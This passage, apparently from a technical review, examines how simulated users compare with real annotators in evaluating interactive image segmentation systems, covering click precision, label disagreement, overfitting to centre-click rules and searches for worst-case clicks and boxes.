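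People can click close to the centre when they have clear instructions and training. In *Prompting with the human-touch*, 20 medical students marked the centres of bones and implants in CT scans. Their instructions defined the centre as the point farthest from the edge, and they practised with written feedback until they followed the definition consistently. Half their points were within 1.5 mm of the exact centre. When the same student marked a slice twice, the two points were typically 1 mm apart. Students had more trouble with long, thin or ring-shaped structures than with round ones.

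Although these differences were small, replacing the computed points and boxes with the students' lowered the average Dice score by 2.1 percentage points for models that segment single slices and by 1.1 for three-dimensional models. The students made all their marks before seeing any mask, so the experiment measures how precisely they could follow the rule, not how they would correct a system's mask.

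In two other studies, people did better than simulated users. *PinPoint3D* (2025) had six beginners segment parts of objects in three-dimensional scenes after 15 minutes of practice. After three clicks, they reached an IoU of 61.9% on one dataset and 64.5% on another, compared with 54.7% and 55.1% for a simulated user. After five clicks, the difference was at most one percentage point on either dataset. With so few participants, the size of the difference after three clicks is uncertain.

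Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, found a larger and more lasting advantage for people over simulated users. A radiologist, a medical student and three people without medical backgrounds used SAM to outline lung nodules in CT scans. When SAM received inputs only once, people's inputs and simulated inputs computed from the ground truth gave almost the same Dice score, 65.3% and 65.4%. When both could keep adding inputs, people reached 84.8% and the simulated users 75.4%.

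Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. All five people had practised on 30 images and could see how SAM responded to each click. In one demonstration, the radiologist segmented the same nodule seven times. The first attempt took 14 clicks, while the sixth and seventh took three each, with the clicks closer to the nodule's edge. This was a single case, and the radiologist also became familiar with that nodule. The larger comparison doesn't isolate the effect of click position either, because people kept clicking until they were satisfied with the mask.

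These results don't contradict the finding that the centre-click rule often understates the number of clicks. The crowd workers made isolated clicks without seeing the results, so they couldn't learn what worked. People who can learn may find positions that suit a particular system better than the centre does, as the greedy policy did in Kohli and colleagues' comparison.

### Why the 2012 participants stayed near the centre

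The interface in Kohli and colleagues' study encouraged participants to place dots near the middle of an error. The correct cut-out stayed on the screen, so they could judge the shape of each error while choosing where to click. The program also shrank dots near a boundary, so a dot in the middle marked more pixels. In the crowdsourced collection, a click was just a point, and workers had to remember the target after it had disappeared from the screen.

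The tasks also differed. The 2012 participants were correcting errors in small photographs, and many errors must have been too small for a dot to land far from the middle. Nearly 40% of the crowdsourced clicks were first clicks on whole objects, which give people much more room to choose where to click. Benenson and colleagues' annotators corrected errors, like the 2012 participants, but they made up to four clicks before the mask changed and had to spread them out when an error was large.

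Incentives may explain some of the remaining difference. The 2012 participants saw the effect of every dot and could finish sooner by placing dots well. Benenson and colleagues' annotators cared about quality, but they waited days for a new mask and had little chance to learn which positions worked best.

The measures can also make the studies seem to disagree more than they do. Clicks spread along the middle line of a missing tail can all have a depth ratio of 1, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would probably still distinguish them from the clicks of a simulator that always chooses the same point on that line. People can therefore stay far from the edges, as they did in 2012, and still click in many places that the centre-click rule never chooses.

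No study has varied the interface, task and incentives separately on the same pictures, so we can't say how much each contributed. Only the way of displaying the target has been tested directly, in the crowdsourced comparison of cut-outs, silhouettes and borders.

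## When people make errors or disagree with the reference answer

In most of the click studies on photographs, people had just seen the correct cut-out, so they had little reason to click outside it. A doctor outlining a tumour has no such guide. The tumour's edge may be blurred, and another doctor might draw it elsewhere. The reference mask, which medical researchers usually call the label, records only one answer, so a doctor's clicks can conflict with it.

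### Why a robot user never disputes the label

The protocol in *SAMI3D-DW* is typical of simulated users: "Every prompt is derived from a reference mask." The simulated user therefore can't place a foreground click outside the mask, even when the mask is doubtful.

Suppose a scan shows two tumours, and the person who drew the label overlooked one. If a system finds both, the robot user treats the overlooked tumour as an error and places a background click on it. A system that misses the same tumour gets a perfect score. A doctor would leave the first system's mask alone and add the missing tumour to the second system's.

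A simulated user of this kind also can't run on an unlabelled scan. *TriSegAgent* (2026) avoids this problem by using a vision-language model to choose the clicks. These clicks could disagree with a label, but that alone wouldn't make them resemble a doctor's.

Disagreement is most likely on difficult targets, which many tests leave out. Esmaeili, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for clinically driven interactive segmentation evaluation*, criticise researchers for concentrating on targets that automatic methods already handle well. They want more tests on very small lesions and on tumours with ambiguous boundaries. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* points out that some of these targets have more than one plausible outline. A test with a single label scores the other plausible outlines as partly wrong.

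### How closely experts agree

The masks drawn by the nine medical residents in the study by Reen and colleagues had an average Dice score of 0.89 when compared with one another. NoC@90 requires a Dice score of about 0.95 against the label, which is a closer match than the residents achieved with each other.

*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that turns marks on a single slice into a three-dimensional mask. A radiologist used it to segment 12 tumours in CT and MRI scans, and the study compared the results with outlines of the same tumours that a resident and a specialist in radiation oncology drew by hand.

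| Masks compared | Median Dice |
|---|---|
| Resident and specialist, both by hand | 0.842 |
| Radiologist with nnInteractive, and specialist | 0.794 |
| Radiologist with nnInteractive, and resident | 0.853 |

The radiologist's masks would score about six points higher against the resident's outlines than against the specialist's, even with the same clicks and the same system. Isensee and colleagues found no significant difference between these scores and the agreement between the two experts, and concluded that the system performs at expert level. But with only 12 tumours, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference of five points. The time saving was much clearer, at 179 seconds per tumour with nnInteractive compared with 635 by hand. The user study didn't include a simulated user, so it can't show whether one would have predicted the scores or the times.

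Even an experienced radiologist's drawing may not match a label closely. In the lung nodule study by Dong and colleagues, the senior radiologist's hand-drawn masks had a Dice score of 85.3% with the labels, compared with 84.2% for the medical student and 81.1% for the people without medical backgrounds. A program had produced most of the label outlines, and a radiologist had checked them and redrawn the unsatisfactory ones.

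### Two studies of whole-body PET scans

In *Rethinking Annotator Simulation*, Marinov, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how often people's clicks contradict the labels and built a robot user whose clicks also contradict them. They used positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. Tumours usually appear bright, but so do some healthy organs, such as the brain and the bladder. The images are coarse, and a patient may have many tumours.

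Four annotators with medical backgrounds segmented the same 10 scans, and in a second study four others segmented 6 scans. All the scans came from AutoPET, a public collection of scans from patients with melanoma, lung cancer or lymphoma. The annotators placed ten pairs of clicks on each scan, with one click on a lesion and one on the background, and the system updated its mask after every pair.

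In the first study, 25% of the clicks fell outside the labelled lesions. The researchers' formula covers ten clicks per scan, which suggests it counts only the lesion clicks. If so, about 100 of the 400 lesion clicks contradicted the label. Marinov and colleagues explain that some clicks landed just outside a lesion because its edge was blurred, while others were on bright areas well away from any labelled lesion.

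### Measuring user shift

The researchers compared people with robot users on five measures. The last three columns below contain invented percentages to show the calculation.

| Measure | Definition | Person | Robot user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Share of clicks inside the label | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| Centredness | For clicks inside the label, distance to the edge ÷ (distance to the edge + distance to the centre) | 40 | 60 | 20 |
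| Spread | Labelled lesions clicked at least once ÷ the number of lesions or of clicks, whichever is smaller | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Proximity | For clicks outside the label, average of 1 ÷ distance to the label | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Improvement | Share of clicks that raise the Dice score | 70 | 75 | 5 |

A click 2 voxels from the edge of a lesion and 6 from its centre has a centredness of 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. If ten clicks land in six of a patient's 15 lesions, the spread is 6 / 10, or 60%. Proximity is 100% for a click one voxel outside the label and 10% for a click ten voxels outside.

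User shift is the average of the five differences, which is 80 / 5 = 16 in this example. With several annotators, the researchers calculate it for each one and take the average. User shift measures input agreement, and a lower value means the robot user behaves more like people.

They also measure result agreement by the gap in Dice. After each of the ten steps, they take the absolute difference between the robot user's score and each person's score on the same scan, then average all these differences.

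### A robot user with built-in errors

The altered robot user starts from the centre-click rule and adds two kinds of error:

1. Find the centre of the largest error region.
2. With a set probability, replace that point with a random one outside the label, choosing brighter voxels more often.
3. With another set probability, move the point by a random distance of up to 35 voxels along each of the three axes.

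The program randomly and independently decides whether to replace a click and whether to move it, so it can do both. Each has a 13.4% probability, so the chance that neither happens is 0.866 × 0.866, or 75%. The remaining 25% matches the share of people's clicks that fell outside the labels.

Marinov and colleagues compared several versions of this robot user with four existing robot users. User shift and the Dice gap are in percentage points.

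| Robot user | User shift, first study | Dice gap, first study | User shift, second study | Dice gap, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of largest error | 27.4 | 8.7 | 30.0 | 8.5 |
| Random, favouring uncertain voxels | 35.0 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| Random error, deeper voxels more likely | 28.5 | 9.2 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Random error, all voxels equally likely | 29.5 | 11.6 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
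| Altered, 25% moved | 9.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Altered, 25% on bright unlabelled areas | 11.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Altered, 13.4% of each | 6.8 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

Compared with the centre-click rule, the best version reduced user shift from 27.4 to 6.8 and the gap in Dice from 8.7 to 3.6 points. The researchers had chosen its settings to suit the first study, so they could expect a good result in that study. The second study is a fairer test because it used different people and scans, and its results were almost the same. But it had only six scans, and both studies used the same system and took their scans from the same collection. The settings might not suit another kind of image or another group of annotators.

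The fall in user shift is harder to interpret than the fall in the Dice gap. A 25-point difference in conformity adds only 5 points to user shift, so most of the original 27.4 must come from the other measures. One of these is proximity. A conventional robot user never clicks outside the label, so it has no distances to average and no natural value for proximity. Whatever value the researchers assigned could have added a lot to its user shift. The Dice gap doesn't have this problem because it compares the scores directly.

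Across settings of the altered robot user in the first study, user shift and the gap in Dice had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell below 0.8 when the researchers left out any one of the five measures. Some correlation is expected because the improvement measure depends on Dice scores. The correlation also covers only variants of a single robot user, so it doesn't show that user shift would correctly compare robot users of very different designs.

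The altered robot user is also less lifelike than its scores suggest. It matched people best with maximum shifts of 20 to 35 voxels. The voxels measure 2 by 2 by 3 millimetres, so a shift of 35 voxels can move a click 70 millimetres across the body and 105 millimetres along it, far more than a slip over a blurred edge. When the robot user chooses a bright area outside the label, it may pick the brain or the bladder, which someone with medical training would rarely mistake for a tumour. It therefore reproduces roughly how often people's clicks contradict the label and how much this affects the score, but not necessarily where people click or why.

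### Higher scores for the simulated user

Hadlich, Marinov and colleagues (2023) introduced SW-FastEdit, the PET system used in both studies, in *Sliding Window FastEdit*. They had a medical doctor, a radiologist and two medical students segment as many scans as they could in 80 minutes, again with exactly ten pairs of clicks per scan. The table shows the average Dice scores on the ten scans that all four completed.

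| User or model | Dice |
|---|---|
| SW-FastEdit without clicks | 51.4% |
| Separate automatic model | 61.7% |
| Medical student | 64.7% |
| Medical student | 65.7% |
| Radiologist | 67.7% |
| Medical doctor | 72.5% |
| Simulated user | 78.5% |

The simulated user scored 6 points higher than the best of the four annotators and almost 11 points higher than their average. The difference matters even more when deciding whether an interactive system is worth using. The simulated user improved on the automatic model by 16.8 points and the people improved on it by an average of 5.9, so a simulated test would have made the benefit look nearly three times as large. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten scans and scores varied widely between them.

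The two PET papers may describe some of the same sessions. Hadlich and colleagues' study and the first study by Marinov and colleagues each used four annotators and ten scans, and both were done with the same annotation laboratory in Essen. The papers also share several authors. Neither states whether the annotators were the same, so it is safest not to count the two studies as independent evidence.

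The requirement to place ten pairs may have lowered people's scores. The radiologist in Hadlich and colleagues' study said that most scans needed only three or four updates. Annotators still had to place six or seven more clicks on lesions after that, and may have used some of them on bright spots they would otherwise have left alone. The same rule applied in the studies by Marinov and colleagues, so fewer than 25% of clicks might have fallen outside the labels if people could have stopped when they were satisfied.

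### Imprecise marks on a known target

The study of bones and implants in *Prompting with the human-touch* shows the harm imprecision does when there is little room for disagreement. Bones have much clearer edges in CT than tumours have in PET. Trained medical students marked 404 slices from CT scans of wrists, lower legs, shoulders and hips.

When two students marked the same slice, their points were typically 1.4 millimetres apart. The students missed about 4% of the structures altogether. Their marks lowered the average Dice score by only 1 to 2 points, but the effect differed between models.

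| Model | Marks | Dice, computed marks | Dice, students' marks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicoSAM2D, single slices | Box and point | 91.3% | 86.5% | 4.7 |
| Smallest SAM 2.1, single slices | Box and point | 91.8% | 89.7% | 2.2 |
| Med-SAM2, whole scans | Box | 79.6% | 77.1% | 2.5 |
| nnInteractive, whole scans | Box and point | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.3 |

SAM 2.1 was barely ahead of MedicoSAM2D with computed marks, but led by about 3 points with the students' marks. The computed marks alone would have given little reason to choose between the two models. Small differences in where a mark is placed can also greatly change the result on an individual scan. In one example, SAM 2.1 produced two wrist masks from nearly identical points placed by the same student, and the Dice score between the masks was only 72.5%.

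The students in the study took about 4.2 seconds for a point and 11.4 seconds for a box. The ultrasound paper that converts inputs into seconds assumes 2 seconds for a point and 4 seconds for a box. The tasks differ, but those assumptions would have underestimated these students' time by more than half.

The drop of 1 to 2 points is much smaller than the 11-point difference on PET scans. The comparison is rough, because the PET annotators corrected masks over ten steps and the students marked each slice only once. Still, it suggests that imprecise marks alone don't explain the PET result, and that much of the difference came from how annotators found tumours and decided what counted as one.

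### When people score higher

Dong and colleagues' lung nodule study had the opposite result. People scored 84.8%, compared with 70.8% for simulated users that corrected errors step by step with the same number of clicks as people typically used. The article's text understates this gap because it attributes a simulated score of 75.4% to repeated corrections, while the accompanying table lists that score for programs that placed five or ten points all at once.

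Deciding what to segment was easier here than in the PET studies. The researchers excluded patients with more than one nodule, so people didn't have to search the whole body and judge which of many bright spots were tumours. People could also undo a click, and they stopped when they were satisfied.

People could also use their knowledge of the anatomy. In one illustrated case, a nodule had a hollow centre. A program following the centre-click rule put its first click in the hollow, and SAM segmented the hollow but not the wall around it. The radiologist clicked on the wall instead. When a nodule was attached to the lining of the lung, the radiologist learned to place a background click where the two met, which removed all the surplus area in one step. The program clicked further away and removed only part of it. These are selected examples, but they show that a rule based only on the shape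 of the error can produce a poorly placed click even when the label is right.

### A mistake by the user or a fault in the label

A click outside the label can mean that either the user or the label is wrong. Suppose a label contains one tumour of 100 voxels. A doctor also marks a bright area of 25 voxels elsewhere, and the system segments both areas perfectly. The robot user marks only the tumour. The table shows the Dice score of each mask, first with the original label and then with a label that includes the second area.

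| Mask | Original label | Label with both areas |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's, both areas | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Robot user's, one area | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If the bright area is the bladder, the doctor made a mistake and 0.89 is a fair score. A test should then include such mistakes, because a system that makes them easy to notice and undo is better for real users. If the area is a tumour, the doctor was right, and scoring against the original label penalises the system for following a correct instruction. In that case, adding errors to the simulated user would bring its score closer to people's, but both scores would be wrong and the label would still need correcting.

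Marinov and colleagues describe the clicks outside the labels as experts disagreeing with the ground truth. But they don't report that anyone re-examined the disputed areas, so it's unknown how many of the clicks were mistakes. The success of the version with equal shares of the two errors doesn't show this either, because the researchers chose those shares to match people's overall behaviour, not to identify the cause of each click. An independent reader could review the disputed areas without knowing which came from the label and which from an annotator. The researchers could then correct the labels and recalculate everyone's scores.

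A user can disagree with the reference label without either being wrong. On a blurred edge, a click one voxel outside the label may be as defensible as one inside it. A score that tolerates small differences suits such cases better than Dice alone. One such score is normalised surface Dice, which measures how much of the two outlines lies within a set distance of each other. Esmaeili and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside ordinary Dice. The user may also want a different object from the one in the label. Isensee and colleagues give the example of a liver with a tumour, where one person may want the whole organ and another only the healthy part. They trained nnInteractive on several versions of such labels so that it could segment whichever the user wants.

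*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* recommends recording the disagreement in areas where experts still differ after a review, instead of forcing a single answer. It also proposes testing systems with one simulated user who disagrees and another who doesn't respond. It warns that even some studies with real people avoid the problem. In one, 16 imaging researchers saw the target mask before marking it, so the study shows how efficiently people can reproduce a known answer, but not how they would judge a boundary themselves.

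Disagreement also affects how high a tester should set the target. Esmaeili and colleagues set a separate target for each task, at the Dice score that nnU-Net, an automatic model trained for that task, reached or exceeded on three-quarters of the scans. The target is therefore lower for harder tasks, but it still depends on a single label. Agreement between experts could also be the basis for a target. For the 12 tumours in Isensee and colleagues' study, a target above about 0.84 would require a closer match than the resident and the specialist typically had with each other.

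## What goes wrong when everything depends on one robot user

A robot user can supply inputs for both training and testing a system. If the same rule generates both sets of inputs, the system is tuned to one pattern and works best for users who follow it. The test can't reveal this fault, because it scores the system on the same pattern.

### How a score can rise without helping anyone

A segmentation network retrained using only clicks in the exact centre of each error may learn that an error extends about equally far on every side of a click. If the network then misses a dog's tail and someone clicks near the tail's edge, it may add a strip of carpet on one side and leave out part of the tail on the other.

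| Version of the network | Clicks needed, centre rule | Clicks needed, people |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 6 | 7 |
| After retraining on centre clicks | 4 | 8 |

A developer who retrains and tests the network using only the centre-click rule would report a third less work, although people now need an extra click. Using the rule for only training or only testing is less harmful. Testing the retrained network with people would have revealed the problem. If the developer had trained on varied clicks and tested only with centre clicks, the score might be too good, but the training would not have made the network worse for people.

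Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin (2021), in *Reviving Iterative Training with Mask Guidance for Interactive Segmentation*, describe both faults in their own work. When they trained networks with corrective clicks at the centre of each error, the networks overfitted to the number-of-clicks score. They performed worse and behaved erratically when a user clicked near the border of an object or an error. The researchers therefore placed each corrective click at random within an inner region covering a quarter of the error's area. They give no figures for how much this helped, and their published tests still click at the centre of each error.

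Their solution also covers only part of the problem. In a round error, the inner quarter is a disc with half the radius, so someone equally likely to click anywhere in the error would click outside that disc three-quarters of the time. The training did include some more widely scattered clicks, because each simulated session began with random ones.

### Twenty-seven networks and twenty-seven robot users

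In 2019, Amrehn and colleagues tested how networks perform when the pattern of input differs from the one they trained on. They trained one network on each of 27 robot user configurations, then ran every network with the inputs of all 27. The task was to outline liver tumours in CT slices taken during treatment. They drew 90 slices from 38 scans, using 81 for training and 9 for testing.

Each network received the image and two maps, one showing each pixel's distance to the nearest foreground seed and the other its distance to the nearest background seed. The table ranks the networks by their total scores over all 27 sets of inputs.

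| Robot user | Where it places seeds | Configurations | Ranks of the networks trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of labels wrong | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |
| Random, all labels correct | Anywhere, 1, 5 or 10 at a time | 3 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | At random, but spaced apart | 18 | 3, 5, 6, 8–13, 17, 19–26 |
| Wang and colleagues | At random inside errors | 4 | 14, 15, 16, 18 |
| Centre-click rule | Centre of the largest error | 1 | 27 |

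Amrehn and colleagues concluded that networks trained on scattered seeds cope well with other patterns, while those trained on more distinctive patterns, such as Wang and colleagues', do better on their own pattern but less well on others. The top and bottom of the ranking fit this conclusion. All four networks trained on purely random seeds came in the top seven, and the one trained on centre clicks came last. But eight of the 18 networks trained on Xu and colleagues' scattered seeds ranked below every network trained on Wang and colleagues' pattern.

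The researchers' totals also gave the most weight to one family of robot users, since 18 of the 27 sets of test inputs came from variations on Xu and colleagues' design. Averaging within each family first would have given the centre-click rule and Wang and colleagues' pattern more weight. The size of the differences is hard to judge because the paper shows the scores only as shades in a chart.

The number of seeds may matter as much as their position. The centre-click rule adds one seed at a time, while some configurations of Xu and colleagues' robot user add 20. If the chart's labels follow the order in which the paper lists the settings, the three networks trained on correctly labelled random seeds ranked by number of seeds, with 10 first, 5 second and 1 third.

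### Where the first inputs came from

A robot user that corrects errors needs a mask with errors to correct. Only a trained network could produce a realistic one, but the network can't be trained without the corrections. Amrehn and colleagues avoided this problem by running the robot users on GrowCut, an older algorithm in which labels spread from seeds to neighbouring pixels, and recording the seeds they placed. They rejected algorithms such as GrabCut because the results depended too little on where the seeds were.

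The recorded corrections therefore responded to GrowCut's mistakes. The paper describes no later round of corrections to the networks' own mistakes, so the experiment probably shares the weakness of any prerecorded session. This would affect only the centre-click rule and Wang and colleagues' robot user, since the others ignore the current mask. These are also the two patterns the researchers would call distinctive. The networks trained on these two may have coped poorly with other inputs partly because they had learned from corrections to another algorithm's errors.

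### Whether training should imitate the particular user

Amrehn and colleagues concluded from their results that developers should build a robot user that imitates the person who will operate the system, and train the network on the robot's inputs. *Interactive CNN Robot User Investigation for Medical Image Segmentation*, a poster by Amrehn, Strumia and colleagues on the same experiment, calls a close match to that person's inputs "imperative".

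The experiment doesn't test this advice, because no real users took part and none of the 27 configurations imitated a particular person. The test set also had only nine slices, so one failure that lowers a slice's Dice score from 0.9 to 0 reduces the average by 0.1. The 90 slices came from 38 scans, so some scans must have supplied more than one, and the paper doesn't report whether slices from the same scan appeared in both training and testing.

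The results support training on varied inputs at least as well as they support personalised training. A network that handles many input patterns would suit a hospital where several doctors share one system. It would also suit a doctor whose habits change with practice, whereas a personalised network might need retraining. Personalised training could still be better for one person with stable habits. To find out, researchers could record several doctors, train one network per doctor and another on a mixture of their inputs, and compare the networks in new sessions with the same doctors.

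### Searching for clicks that lower accuracy

Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues (2024), in *TETRIS*, measured how much accuracy depends on exactly where a user clicks. They first collected 1,800 clicks through a crowdsourcing site, of which 600 were first clicks on objects in 40 photographs and 1,200 were corrections to masks from RITM, the system by Sofiiuk and colleagues. The distance between people's clicks and the point given by the centre-click rule averaged more than 15% of the object's diagonal and sometimes reached half of it. People's clicks matched the rule well on simple shapes such as a pizza and poorly on long, thin ones such as a snake.

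Testing every possible first click on a single image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took over four hours on one graphics processor. The researchers therefore wrote a program to search for bad clicks:

1. Start at the point chosen by the centre-click rule.
2. Use the network's internal calculations to find which way to move the click to make the mask worse, and move it.
3. Keep the new position only if the IoU falls and the click remains about as well inside the error as before.
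4. After at most ten moves, make the worst click found, update the mask, and search for the next click.

A second search looks for clicks that improve the mask. Both searches continue for ten clicks, and the score is roughly the average IoU over those clicks. The researchers tested 23 versions of various systems on five sets of photographs. The gap between the best and worst series ranged from 1.2 to 14.5 percentage points. The next table shows results for five of the versions on the researchers' own photographs.

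| System | IoU, worst clicks found | IoU, best clicks found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest SimpleClick | 93.0% | 95.4% | 2.4 |
| CFR-ICL | 92.4% | 96.1% | 3.7 |
| RITM, medium version | 90.3% | 93.1% | 2.8 |
| Smallest SAM | 86.0% | 93.6% | 7.6 |
| Smallest SAM-HQ | 79.6% | 94.2% | 14.5 |

The smallest SAM-HQ model scores one point higher than RITM with the best clicks but nearly 11 points lower with the worst. Scores under the centre-click rule correlated strongly with the best-click scores, so an ordinary benchmark would do little to reveal this weakness.

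The first click can matter much more in individual cases than in these averages. In one case, RITM reached an IoU of 95% from a centre click and 50% from the worst click found, though a second click brought both masks above 95%. The centre can also be a very poor place to click. In another case, SAM reached only 3% from the centre and 93% from a better click. Both cases were chosen as illustrations and don't show how often such large differences occur.

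### Sensitivity and overfitting

Moskalenko and colleagues say that systems tend to overfit to the centre-click rule. A large gap shows that a system is sensitive to click position, but training on centre clicks can't be the only cause. SAM was trained on clicks from anywhere in an error, yet its gaps on these photographs, 5.0 to 7.6 points, were larger than those of most versions of SimpleClick. Moskalenko and colleagues also suggest that ambiguous clicks are a cause. Someone who clicks on a slice of pepperoni might want the slice or the whole pizza.

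Two versions of RITM allow a more direct comparison because they use the same basic network and were trained on the same photographs. One was trained only on random clicks. The other was also trained on corrective clicks in the inner part of each error, and it received its previous mask as an extra input. The table shows their results on DAVIS, a set of 345 video frames.

| Measure on DAVIS | Random clicks only | With corrective clicks |
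|---|---|---|
| Clicks to reach 90% IoU, centre rule (Sofiiuk and colleagues) | 6.00 | 5.74 |
| Clicks to reach 90% IoU, predicted human clicks (Antonov and colleagues) | 6.23 | 6.15 |
| IoU, best clicks found (Moskalenko and colleagues) | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| IoU, worst clicks found (Moskalenko and colleagues) | 82.5% | 80.1% |

The version with corrective clicks was ahead by 0.26 clicks under the centre-click rule but by only 0.08 with predicted human clicks, and it did worse with the worst clicks found. One would expect this if part of its advantage came from learning a pattern close to the one in the test. On the other four sets of photographs, however, it also did better with the worst clicks. The additional input could explain some of the differences too.

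### Boxes drawn by 2,500 people

In tests that start with a box, the robot user's equivalent of the centre-click rule is usually to supply a tight box, the smallest rectangle that contains the whole reference mask. *BREPS* compared tight boxes with boxes drawn by 2,500 people on a crowdsourcing site, half of them on computers and half on phones. Each person drew ten boxes, which gave 50 boxes for each of 500 images. The images came from seven sets of ordinary photographs and three sets of medical images.

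Participants saw the image for three seconds and the target alone for another three before drawing their box from memory. Boxes drawn on phones were looser than those drawn on computers. On most of the sets, the tightness of a box correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting mask (about 0.4 or less), so drawing more carefully would not reliably solve the problem.

The study tested 15 general-purpose models. When 50 people drew boxes around the same object, the standard deviation of the IoU was mostly between 8 and 17 percentage points, and the researchers put the typical spread at about 15. They also found that two boxes differing by a single pixel in one coordinate could produce very different masks.

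They then searched for the worst plausible box. The search started from the tight box and took 50 steps, much like the search for bad clicks. To keep the boxes realistic, the researchers scored each one by its difference from the tight box:

difference = 1 − IoU of the two boxes + a penalty for the distance between their centres + a penalty for different proportions

They fitted a curve to the differences measured in people's boxes and penalised the search for choosing unlikely values. The curve's average is about 0.22. If the tight box measures 100 by 100 pixels and someone draws it 5 pixels too large on every side, the IoU of the two boxes is 10,000 / 12,100, or 0.83, and the difference is 0.17. The search could therefore use boxes with that margin without a heavy penalty.

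On average, the worst boxes found lowered the IoU by about 30 points compared with tight boxes. The best ones raised it by about 3, so the tight box isn't the best possible input.

### The worst case and the typical one

Most people would see a drop much smaller than 30 points. The next table compares real people with the search on COCO, one of the sets of ordinary photographs. People drew boxes for 50 of its objects, and the search covered all 800.

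| Model | Tight box, 50 objects | People's boxes, 50 objects | Tight box, 800 objects | Worst box found, 800 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-HQ 2 | 90.9% | 86.6% | 89.5% | 66.6% |
| Largest SAM-HQ | 89.3% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 76.7% |
| Largest SAM 2.1 | 89.2% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 59.8% |
| Largest SAM | 88.6% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 74.7% |

People's boxes lowered the average IoU by 2 to 4 points, and the worst boxes lowered it by 11 to 28. A person would get the worst-case average only by drawing the most damaging box around every object. Someone choosing a model for everyday use would learn more from the results with people's boxes, where SAM-HQ and SAM-HQ 2 score nearly the same. The worst case, where SAM-HQ scores 10 points higher, matters more when a bad mask would have serious consequences and nobody will check it.

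The worst boxes may still be atypical despite the realism penalty, because the penalty depends only on how much a box differs from the tight one. Two boxes with the same difference get the same penalty, even if people often draw one and almost never the other. The researchers found that boxes sampled at random from their curve were statistically indistinguishable from people's. That supports the curve as a description of people's boxes in general, but it doesn't show how often anyone would draw the boxes the search found.

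The worst clicks in *TETRIS* may be even less typical. *BREPS*, which shares some authors with it, notes that they can land exactly on an object's boundary, where people rarely click. But neither search is certain to find the worst input, so a system could do worse than its reported worst case. The harm also depends on whether the user can make corrections. In *TETRIS*, the gap between the results of the best and worst series of clicks narrowed as clicks were added, whereas *BREPS* measured the mask after a single box.

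### Testing with several simulated users

A tester can run several robot users instead of depending on one, and report the average, the spread and the worst result. The next table gives made-up click counts for two systems.

| Simulated user | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the error | 3 | 5 |
| Slightly off centre | 4 | 6 |
| Anywhere in the error | 4 | 6 |
| Along the middle line | 5 | 6 |
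| Near the edge | 14 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Worst | 14 | 7 |

A tester who used only centre clicks would choose system A. The averages are equal, and the other two rows show that A works badly for people who click near edges. If only one person in fifty clicks there, A may still be the better choice. The simple average treats all five simulated users as equally common, so the tester should weight each one by how often real people behave that way. Antonov and colleagues' benchmark does this by giving each of its ten groups an equal share of the predicted clicks. At least one simulated user should follow a pattern that was not used in training, or the test may miss overfitting.

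A small spread in scores is only useful if the average is also good. On COCO, the largest RobustSAM model had one of the smallest gaps between its best and worst boxes, at 14 points, but it did poorly throughout, with an IoU of only 34% for a tight box.

Results can also vary because people give different inputs or because a model is too sensitive to small differences. *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI* (2026) proposes measuring these separately. Clearer instructions or a second reader may help when users disagree about where a lesion is, but the model needs to be improved if one-pixel shifts change the mask. In *Prompting with the human-touch*, two three-dimensional models gave stable results when the same student repeated a mark, but not always when different students marked the same scan. A test that only adds small random shifts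 to one person's marks would have missed this variation between students.

The number and distribution of inputs should vary too. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) reports results for two models on 120 CT scans, using points placed by participants. With ten points per scan, nnInteractive had a Dice score of 0.928 and ScribblePrompt only 0.161. With one point on every slice that contained the target, about 96 per scan, ScribblePrompt reached 0.717. ScribblePrompt works on one slice at a time, so ten points could cover only about a tenth of those slices. If the target were the same size on every slice, even perfect masks on ten of them would give a Dice score of only about 0.19 for the whole scan. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how well ScribblePrompt segments a slice, though it shows that the model needs far more input than nnInteractive.

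Testing with ten simulated users takes about ten times as many runs as testing with one, which is practical for most final comparisons but may be too slow for checking every small change during development. Searching for the worst case can take much longer. Moskalenko and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per click on one graphics processor. At that speed, searching for the best and worst series of ten clicks on all 2,531 objects in their collection would take nearly six days per model, although several processors could share the work. Searching for bad boxes is faster, at under 2 seconds per box for the smallest SAM on a newer processor, or about half an hour for 1,000 objects.

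Tests often omit even the simpler option of using more than one click rule. *MMMS* had no human users available for testing and relied on a single rule. A tester in the same position could add a second rule that clicks away from the centre, which would double the number of runs. This also works for a model available only through a web service, whereas the searches in *TETRIS* and *BREPS* need access to the model's internal calculations.

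## Rule-based simulated people in dialogue and preference learning

In segmentation, a robot user finds every wrong pixel by comparing two masks. A system that books restaurants by voice, or a robot that learns to walk by asking people which of two attempts looked better, produces nothing a program could compare so directly, so its simulated users need a different reference. In dialogue, the reference is a goal given to the simulated user before the conversation begins. In preference learning, it is a reward, a number of points for each step of the robot's behaviour, which is available to the simulated person but not to the learning algorithm.

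### A goal and a stack of things to say

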